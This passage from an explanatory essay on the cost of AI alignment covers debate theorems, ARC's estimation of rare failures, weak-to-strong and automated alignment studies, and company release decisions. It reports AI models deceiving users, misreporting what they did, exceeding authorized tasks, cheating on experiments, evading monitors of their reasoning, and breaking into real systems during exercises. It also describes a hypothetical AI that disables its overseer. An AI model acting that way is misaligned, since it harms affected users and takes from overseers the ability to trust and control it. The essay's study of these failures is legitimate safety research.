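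An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 1,000. The estimator could then keep its 30% estimate by doubting each step by 0.07 percentage points, and the prover would gain almost nothing for being right.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the depth of the debate, q the number of subclaims at each level and n the length of the question in bits. The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest provers:

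- If some available prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, except on a small share of questions.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to P(correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P(correct) is how often the prover's answer is right and η is a margin of error. This estimator is a circuit of size O(q·2³ᵍ·n·d²/η²), with 2³ᵍ read as 2 to the power 3q, and it can consult the prover's model at each gate.

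With ρ = 4 and d = 1, an honest prover earns at least 0.0625. If η is 0.00625, a prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.044. Developers can therefore use the average reward to judge whether training has worked. They also need only about ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, while simple recursive debate can require qᵈ. For four levels of 12 subclaims (d = 4, q = 12) with ρ = 4, that is about 256 debates instead of 20,736.

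The bound on the estimator's size is much larger. It includes the factor q·2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims, 16,384 for four and about 825 billion for the 12 studies. In the example, dividing by η² multiplies the bound by another 25,600. The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only in the sense of complexity theory, with q fixed at a small number. A practical estimator might need much less than the bound, or be much less reliable.

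Nobody can construct the estimator the way the proof does, because the proof adjusts its probabilities by gradient descent until the prover can't distinguish them from the truth, and each adjustment requires knowing the truth. The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training still has to find one. The guarantee for the trained prover also depends on reaching an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator gives its best response.

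The second part of the theorem doesn't require stability, so the protocol's safety guarantee is broader than its usefulness guarantee. If every available argument for a true answer is unstable, the prover loses even when both AIs know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs and using debate for less exact evidence. In July 2026, they corrected the main theorem, which had defined stability by the conditional probabilities of the subclaims instead of their individual probabilities.

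Both debate theorems cover the correctness of answers, as human judgment defines it, but not intent alignment. An AI that answers correctly to win debates could pursue something else when no opponent can catch it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to handle systematic errors in human judgment and debaters that hide information in their choice of subclaims. On competitiveness, the theorems show that honesty need not require much more computation than lying, within the limits above, but not that a debater can match an AI that never has to justify itself.

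### Estimating behavior from weights

The prover-estimator guarantee applies to averages, so a prover that fails once in a billion questions would lose almost no reward. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the rate of such failures from a network's weights, without waiting for one to happen.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an account of its work in 2025, begins with a model M and a detector C that labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of C(M(x)) over a distribution of inputs is the probability of catastrophe. Developers could reduce this probability by adversarial training, but if catastrophes happen once in a billion inputs, estimating it by sampling takes billions of runs.

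Knowing the structure of M and C can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Suppose C outputs 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

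ARC doesn't expect people to understand such structure in a real network. Its explanations would be formal objects for an algorithm to read, and they might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. In most research on latent knowledge, by contrast, people are supposed to understand the answers.

The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of zero, and the algorithm checks 100 inputs and finds an output of 1 on each. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. The aim is to avoid trusting a model merely because it behaved well when checked.

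### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as good as sampling at about the same cost. Let M be a type of network with parameters θ. It takes a random context c and a random input x. The matching sampling principle states that every M has an estimator G with the following property. For any θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

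1. G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), about as long as it takes to run the network on 1/ε² samples.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than that of those samples:

   𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼ₓ[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[Varₓ(M(c, x))].

3. G is mechanistic.

For ε = 0.01, G may use about as much computation as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as an estimate from 10,000 samples. Because of the context c, G has to answer a randomly chosen question about the network. Without c, the explanation could contain the right number and G could copy it.

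An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it. A second version of the principle therefore adds an algorithm that monitors training and builds the explanation as the network learns, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC considers an overhead of 100% a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Christiano hoped for less than this doubling, but it is within the constant factor he would accept.

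Analyzing a network may require observing its training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that a finished network could, in the worst case, be as opaque as such a program.

### Where the estimates beat sampling

By late 2025, ARC had algorithms that compete with sampling on several problems that don't involve a trained network. One problem is to estimate how much of a sphere lies on the correct side of many randomly chosen planes. Others concern random logical formulas and random matrices.

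The most detailed results are for random multilayer perceptrons, networks with randomly chosen weights in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network of this kind over normally distributed inputs.

The calculation is easy for a single unit. Suppose the unit computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two independent standard normal inputs and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then z has a standard deviation of 5, and the average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

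After the first layer, the values no longer follow a normal distribution. The method therefore tracks cumulants, which are statistics that include means, covariances and higher-order measures of how a distribution departs from normal. It calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

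For a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches this, and that a more compact version takes only n/ε² when ε is at most of order 1/n. The proofs assume independent normal weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with the more common ReLU function, at a width of 256, the compact algorithms compared with sampling as follows for the same number of arithmetic operations:

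| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the algorithm tracks cumulants of order 4 |

The theory predicts that a wide enough network would restore the advantage at eight layers. Counting arithmetic operations also somewhat overstates the method's efficiency, because smaller calculations outside the matrix multiplications take up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

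They tested rare events by making the final units output 1 above a high threshold and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than one in 5,695, or about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. Sampling does worse than guessing zero across this whole range.

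### Training against unseen failures

These estimates change smoothly with the weights, so developers can use them for training. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in ten million and trains on a million inputs. It has about a 90% chance of never encountering such an input, in which case ordinary training does not correct the failure. An estimate from the weights could still show that the probability of failure is above zero and indicate how to reduce it. The resulting counterpart would use the benchmark's architecture and data, with a safer loss function.

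ARC wants to use its estimator to judge a model's behavior on inputs that nobody can construct, such as those containing the factors of RSA-2048. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, this is the overseer's job.

So far, Wu and colleagues have trained only a small student network to imitate a random one, with widths of 8 and 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the student learned, because the guarantees apply only to random weights. Training creates structure that the algorithm does not use, and explanations are supposed to supply that structure.

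The principle is still unproven for trained networks. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. Its method for random networks doesn't carry over, because training can make the higher-order cumulants matter most. Very deep networks, narrow networks, and recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, are also open problems.

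### Objections to the program

Matching random sampling may be too low a standard for rare failures. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. If one combination in a million opens the lock, guessing that the probability of opening it is zero gives a squared error of 10⁻¹². Trying 1,000 random combinations gives an expected squared error of about 10⁻⁹. The guess is about 1,000 times better by this measure, although it takes no work and would never help anyone make the lock safer.

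ARC accepts that training against catastrophes requires an estimator that beats sampling. It expects an estimator that is never worse than sampling to be much better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure. The example with three independent conditions makes this plausible, and the experiments on rare events show a large advantage over sampling on random networks. Neither is evidence that anyone can find the relevant structure in trained networks.

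David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became skeptical. He objects, among other things, that some facts about a network are accidents that nobody can or should explain, which makes it unclear which facts ARC thinks need explaining. The matching sampling principle partly answers this objection, because it counts an explanation as good enough if it lets the estimator do as well as sampling. Suppose only ten input bits affect a circuit's output, and by chance the output is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations. The explanation only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can spend its time checking the combinations. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's objections, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that its answers had become bolder and easier to falsify, so ARC would succeed or fail faster.

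A reliable estimate would also be only as useful as the detector C. If M is more capable than C, training could teach M to fool the detector, which would lower the estimated probability of catastrophe but not the real one. ARC hopes to recognize outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason, but one researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that he "can't even begin to articulate" how that would work. He also admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. He thinks simple examples would be a major advance, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

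## Measured costs in today's language models

ARC's estimates have so far worked mainly on networks with random weights. To find out what alignment costs in a trained language model, developers have to run the model and compare its scores with those of another. The provisional definition asks for two models built from the same ingredients, one aligned and the other trained for capability alone. Companies have little reason to build such a pair at full scale, since the unaligned model would be expensive to train and risky to sell. Researchers therefore use pairs that are easier to obtain:

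| Pair | What stays the same | What the pair fails to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A model before and after safety training | Architecture and original training data | Total training, and often the starting point, since the "before" model may already have had some alignment training |
| A model trained on a weaker model's answers, and one trained on correct answers | Starting model and questions | Access to correct answers, which nobody has for the hardest tasks |
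| Two successive products | The company | Almost everything |

A model might score 70% on a mathematics test before safety training and 68% afterwards. The drop may come from what the safety training taught, but networks also tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train another copy of the original model for equally long on unrelated material.

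Changing only the training answers gives a cleaner comparison, but it measures accuracy. The model trained on correct answers just had better training data and isn't unaligned in any useful sense.

It is also unclear whether to compare single models or the systems people build from them. According to Anthropic's summary of one of its studies, teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A model could therefore pass every comparison on its own but be part of a team that would fail some of them.

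### Performance gap recovered

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human overseer and a large one in place of an AI that knows more than people do. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the case in which GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. GPT-4 might learn to copy GPT-2's mistakes, or it might do the task better than its supervisor can. Burns and colleagues scored the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

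PGR = (result − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are accuracies, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model reaches 74% under that supervisor, then it has recovered 14 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the large model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's errors.

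A PGR alone does not show whether a model is competitive. In the example, the weakly supervised model is 6 points below the ceiling, which a customer would notice. With the same ceiling and a supervisor at 78%, a model with a PGR of 0.7 would be only 0.6 points below it.

In 2023, ordinary training on the weak model's answers recovered only part of the gap. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how Anthropic later gave the problem to AI agents. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. In the example above, these PGRs correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. Christiano counts research spending like this $18,000 as overhead, but a method that works can be used on many later models.

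The agents' result is impressive for tasks with known answers. But calculating a PGR requires correct answers, so it can't help anyone choose a method for questions that people can't answer. A capable model may also learn to reproduce its human overseers' mistakes, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

### Stories without injuries

Ziegler and colleagues reported Redwood Research's 2022 attempt to stop a language model from describing injuries, an early test of capability and safety together. According to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, Redwood also wanted to know whether the safe version would write worse stories.

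Redwood trained GPT-Neo on about 4,300 stories by fans of the Alex Rider spy novels. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each proposed continuation was to contain an injury, and the system could use only those that scored below 0.8%. In one early demonstration, the only continuation to pass was safe but useless as the next line of an action scene, because it was an author's note in which the supposed writer said this was their first fan fiction.

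Ziegler and colleagues found that they could set a very strict threshold for the filter without significantly reducing the quality of the story continuations that passed. The filter requires extra computation because the system has to generate continuations that it then rejects. If one in five passes, the system generates five for every one it uses, and it also has to run the classifier on them.

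The safety result was the weaker of the two. Training the classifier on 6,000 examples that had fooled it raised the average time Redwood's contractors needed to find another from 13 minutes to 26. They still found some, including one in which a man's knees explode during a romantic scene. Even "injury" needed an eight-page guide, which counts harm to vampires but not to zombies, and there is no comparable guide for intent.

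### Ten failures defined by benchmarks

A much larger test appeared in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehavior out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking.

Each failure had a short description and three to five public benchmarks. Deception, for instance, meant stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured", and the agents tried to raise scores on three parts of a benchmark called MASK. Chen and colleagues then checked the results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. For each benchmark, they calculated

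closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which has the same form as the PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

The study did well on ingredients and overhead. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used text that the target model had generated. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the finished model was no larger than the original. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, so running them cost at most about $960 per failure.

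The best method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Other failures were harder to fix, and in comparison runs on sycophancy the full system closed less than 30% of the gap.

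Monitors found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

In all of this work, "aligned" means scoring well on a fixed set of tests. This makes progress measurable but covers only failures that someone has already turned into a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, although developers would probably train the models this way next.

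### Whether capability stayed the same

To keep an agent from making a model safe by making it useless, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the score on one of three capability tests. The ten methods they chose had these effects:

| Test | What it measures | Effect of the chosen methods |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 300 questions | Knowledge across 57 subjects | Same or higher for eight failures |
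| GSM8K, 200 problems | School mathematics | Same or higher for seven, but 10 points lower for reward hacking and 5 for social bias |
| IFEval, 200 prompts | Following explicit instructions | Lower for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them |

The models mostly kept their knowledge and mathematical ability, but they got worse at following instructions every time. That is awkward for a supposedly aligned model, because following explicit instructions is a large part of what operators want.

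All the drops passed because the tests were small. A score of 70% on 200 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the new model's whole range fell below the old model's, which takes a drop of roughly 12 points. Detecting a one-point drop by the same rule would take about 32,000 prompts.

Any one of the ten drops could be due to chance, but it is less plausible that all of them are. If each result were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the ten runs used only five models, and runs on the same model share a baseline. If results for the same model always moved together, the chance of all ten falling would be one in 32.

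Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the paper's appendix supports. According to the appendix, the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged. The results leave open a possible loss of 12 points, which is large for a counterpart that has to perform "nearly as well" as its benchmark. The tests also omit long chains of reasoning and work that takes days, which are the main reasons to buy the strongest models.

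Chen and colleagues also tried to correct all ten failures at once in stronger models. One group of 12 agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B and another spent a week on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both larger open models, and each group reduced the ten failures together. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had to avoid making any failure significantly worse, raising the model's awareness of being evaluated, or causing more refusals of harmless requests. This is good evidence that some alignment training can take few resources, but the audit score does not measure how the training affected the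 model's other abilities.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Company decisions show the trade-off under commercial pressure. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor had, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized.

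The model was better in at least one respect, as it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But if a user asks a persistent agent to repair a website and it lacks a password it needs, it may look for another way in instead of stopping. Training that rewards finished repairs encourages this behavior as well as useful persistence. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

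OpenAI thus had a capable model but, for the moment, no version aligned enough to sell. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the base model and train it further for later releases.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI figures repeated in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

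*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card (its published safety report), which says the new model scores about the same as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz thinks level scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

On these figures, OpenAI made its product more capable and much cheaper to use while alignment stayed roughly constant. But a counterpart should be compared with GPT-6.1, and these comparisons are with GPT-6. Without scores for GPT-6.1 on the same tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much persistence the company gave up. Outsiders can see a delay of 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared.

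Users may also bear some of the cost. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's developer guide says that GPT-6.2 may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. Each confirmation takes a person's time, which counts as a cost in the steering problem, whether or not the behavior resulted from the problems with GPT-6.1.

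### What a good test result shows

If a model solves a hard problem whose answer did not leak, it has shown that it can solve it. A model might hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, but it can't fake a correct proof. Alignment tests are different because good behavior has more than one explanation. A model that declines to break into a server because its operators wouldn't want it to gets the same score as one that declines because it has recognized a test.

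OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned. When OpenAI gave its models very difficult or impossible security exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. Both results may be correct for the situations tested.

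*Transformer* describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well to pass. OpenAI later added a note, dated September 9, to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

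The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulation, can also be dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

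Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It had complete transcripts and measurements of the model's internal activity, far more information than an ordinary test provides, but found only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

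Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it was rare. Three of the incidents, comprising six runs, were found in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one run in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A failure rate therefore means little without a description of the situations it covers. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It says that designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

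### Studying failures in advance

Christiano argued in 2022 that, despite these difficulties, researchers can almost certainly produce reward hacking in the laboratory before it is dangerous and measure whether a remedy works. He saw a more than 50% chance that they can do the same for models that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, assuming that such models turn out to be a problem at all.

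He reasons that most approaches to alignment depend on something researchers can check early. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internal workings, they can find out whether they understand today's models. He would look for methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic.

He also described an experiment that he thought would persuade AI companies to slow down. In it, an AI gets corrected whenever it tries to cheat, so it behaves well. Once it is capable enough to disable its overseer, it does so without any failed attempts first. Seeing this in a laboratory would show why a long record of good behavior is not enough.

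One objection is that deployed models will have tools and places to keep notes, and may come to store information in places that methods developed in the laboratory do not cover. Christiano conceded that a remedy tested with human overseers might not fail until models exceed human ability, and that dangerous deception might appear without a similar warning in the laboratory.

Anthropic's replication partly supports him. In the simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, much less often than Mythos 5, so developers can track at least this failure from one model to the next. However, Anthropic built the exercise only after the failure happened on the real internet, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated.

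Another of Christiano's early checks concerns methods that work only if a model cannot tell a test from real use. Developers can measure whether a model can tell the difference, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this condition is becoming harder to meet.

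## Whether one definition can cover every algorithm

Each case so far starts from a particular algorithm, and the proposed counterpart depends on that algorithm's details. Christiano described a more general goal in a discussion below a post by Jessica Taylor. She had compared his approach with that of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who preferred to design AI from principles that people understand.

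Taylor thought that if Christiano's approach was doomed, the reason was probably logical. Finding a single good AI system may be far easier than turning arbitrary unaligned systems into competitive aligned ones, because the second task must be possible for every unaligned system. The order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) also matters. In any hotel, for every room there is a key that opens it. The claim that there is a key that opens every room is stronger, and it is true only if the hotel has a master key.

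### One transformation for every AI

Christiano wrote that he was looking for a transformation from "arbitrary AI" to "aligned AI" that takes O(1) work, or no more than some fixed amount. Dai asked whether he meant this:

∃T ∀A: T(A) is aligned, T(A) is as efficient as A, and applying T to A takes at most k units of work.

The limit k is the same for every AI, so a single T would have to work for all of them. Dai thought it obvious that no such T exists, but he gave no argument. T would at least be hard to build. If T ignores A and always returns the same aligned AI, that AI must be as efficient as any that people could ever build. If T examines A, A's author may have made the code impossible to understand. If T leaves A unchanged and adds supervision, the supervision must withstand every possible A, including those designed to defeat it.

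### A recipe for each research program

Christiano answered that O(1) was too strong, and he replaced the arbitrary AI with a research program. In his example, people look for better model classes and optimizers for deep learning and run them on ever larger hardware. He wanted a recipe that takes such intermediate products and makes an aligned AI that can compete with whatever the program produces. Let P(e) be the products of a program P after people have put effort e into it. His version is then:

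∀P ∃R ∀e: R(P(e)) is aligned and competitive with the AI that P yields at e, and the extra cost is sublinear in e.

| | Transformation T | Recipe R |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One T for all AIs | A separate R for each program |
| Input | A finished AI | The hardware, model class and optimizers behind it |
| Performance | As efficient as A | Competitive with the program's output |
| Extra cost | Constant | Sublinear in the program's effort |

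The new limit on development effort is much looser. A recipe that takes 1,000 researcher-years to develop exceeds any small constant limit, but that is only 1% of the effort in a program that has taken 100,000 researcher-years.

The change of input may help even more. For example, ARC hopes to monitor training with an algorithm that would record whatever the model learns, such as a rule of thumb for Go or the fact that a chemical damages the ozone layer. A recipe can use such a record, but T can't, because its only input is the finished AI.

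Christiano suspected that some programs have a recipe and others don't. Without the opening "∀P", the formula describes a property that a program may have or lack. It then guarantees less, but it is more useful as a definition because researchers can apply it to one program at a time.

### What counts as a research program

The result depends on where a program begins and ends. If a program builds one particular AI and then stops, its recipe could ignore the ingredients and return any aligned AI that is just as good. Dai thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible minds. If he is right, every program of this kind has a recipe, although nobody knows how to find it. At the other extreme, if the program is "whatever anyone does to build AI", the recipe has to accept any input and is almost as demanding as T.

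A useful program falls between these extremes, and its products improve in ways people can describe in advance. Model-free reinforcement learning is a good example because the network, optimizer and simulator can all change while the agent still learns from scores.

Christiano's forecast suggests that such descriptions can stay accurate for years. In 2016, he described a possible route to human-level AI in which people combine a large neural network with memory and attention and train it by reinforcement learning. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he judges that this account describes the AI of 2026 well, and he expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be smaller, if anything. However, a recipe could stop working even if the description of the program stays accurate. For example, a recipe that relied on reading a model's written reasoning could fail as soon as models reasoned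 in some other form, even if the training method stayed the same.

### Combining programs

Dai's next objection was that recipes for programs A and B might not give a recipe for A and B combined. People could use the products of both to build a more efficient unaligned AI and have no aligned AI to match it. Conversely, two programs might have no recipe separately but have one together, because each supplies what the other lacks. He concluded that a meaningful claim has to treat the whole world as one big research program.

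The vault example shows how a combination could fail. Suppose program A produces predictors, and its recipe adds a reporter that is almost always right. Program B produces a search, and its recipe works whenever people can check the results. If people use the reporter to check the search's plans, the search may favor the few plans that the reporter gets wrong.

Christiano hoped to find an alignment technique that worked for algorithm A, then one for algorithm B, then one for both together, starting with the combinations that people seem most likely to deploy. He expected that handling A and B separately would often be enough to handle the combination, though some interactions would cause new problems. He also acknowledged that the plan was unlikely to succeed without new abstractions. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, so researchers can't treat each combination as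 a new problem. They need a general result establishing when alignment techniques for separate algorithms can be combined, but nobody has proved one.

### Programs without a recipe

As in their later discussion of Opt, Christiano expected either a way to align each design or an argument for why people can't, and Dai doubted this. Taylor attributed Christiano's view to his experience with technical problems, which he thought are nearly always either tractable or impossible for a good reason. She gave an example of a good reason from statistics. If new data are clearly distinguishable from the training data, a model can behave in any way on the new data, so no one can tell from the training data which models will do well.

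Christiano already had a candidate for such an obstruction. Suppose an AI learns how people judge translations, then searches for the translation that its model of a person rates highest. He thought it might be impossible to match this system with an aligned one, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible too. He added that earlier obstructions had ended up looking surmountable.

Dai expected aligned AI to take more resources for many messy reasons that no single argument could explain. Even a clear argument against one design would cover only a tiny part of what people could build, and the design's developers would assume that some other competitive design could be aligned. Christiano thought such an argument would still be useful because people could either move to a different research program or continue with the problematic one and agree that it needs other safeguards.

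His answer is reasonable if there is another program to move to. But if every leading company follows the program that has no recipe, the argument becomes a case for international restraint, and Dai is right that its audience would have to believe it also applies to every nearby variant of that program.

Taylor described a result that might convince them. Researchers would make aligned versions of several algorithms, and each version would be weaker than the original because it left out some source of the original's power. Each time they studied that source and included it, they would find another one missing. If they also had good reason to believe that this would never end, she would consider it close to a fundamental obstruction.

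### An AI that misleads its operators

Both formulas contain the word "aligned", which Dai tested with a case of his own. He imagined an AI that leads its operators to false philosophical conclusions, especially about their own values, whether through its own actions or by letting messages from hostile AIs reach them. Dai thought such an AI clearly isn't benign. Since people know very little about how they reach true conclusions in philosophy, he asked how Christiano could show that a recipe's output would never do this. The only alternative Dai could see was to presume an AI benign until someone proves otherwise.

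Christiano replied that "malign" means only that an AI is actively optimizing for something bad. A window is benign, he wrote, although it won't protect anyone from a sight that drives them mad. He calls an AI benign if it tries to help its users deliberate in the way they prefer, even if their deliberation goes wrong. Such an AI would also try to let users postpone hard questions when they think that would be better.

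Suppose the trustees of a charity consult an AI about whether digital minds can suffer, and they reach the wrong answer:

| What happened | By Christiano's standard | By Dai's standard |
|---|---|---|
| The AI argued for whichever answer would make the trustees easier to please | Not benign | Not benign |
| The AI helped them deliberate as they asked, but its help led them astray | Benign | Not benign |
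| A rival's AI sent them a misleading argument, and their own AI let it through | Benign | Not benign |

Christiano's verdicts follow from his definition of intent alignment, under which an assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned. These verdicts make it easier for an AI to count as aligned, but more then depends on its competence. Operators whose AI cannot protect them from persuasion may lose their influence to someone whose AI can. That would be a failure of competitiveness, so Dai's case is still a problem for the full definition of an aligned counterpart.

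How serious this problem is depends on how much philosophy an AI needs to understand to keep people in control. Taylor proposed a test case in which an AI keeps a group of people safe in a sealed box, acquires as much power as it can, and asks them after 100 years how to use that power. Christiano thought the AI would only need to understand security and what it means to give the people in the box control of resources, and would not need to answer their philosophical questions. Dai doubted that anyone could convey "secure" well enough to cover a century of unforeseen technology. He also pointed out that an AI under attack can copy itself, move and redesign its own software, but people in a box cannot.

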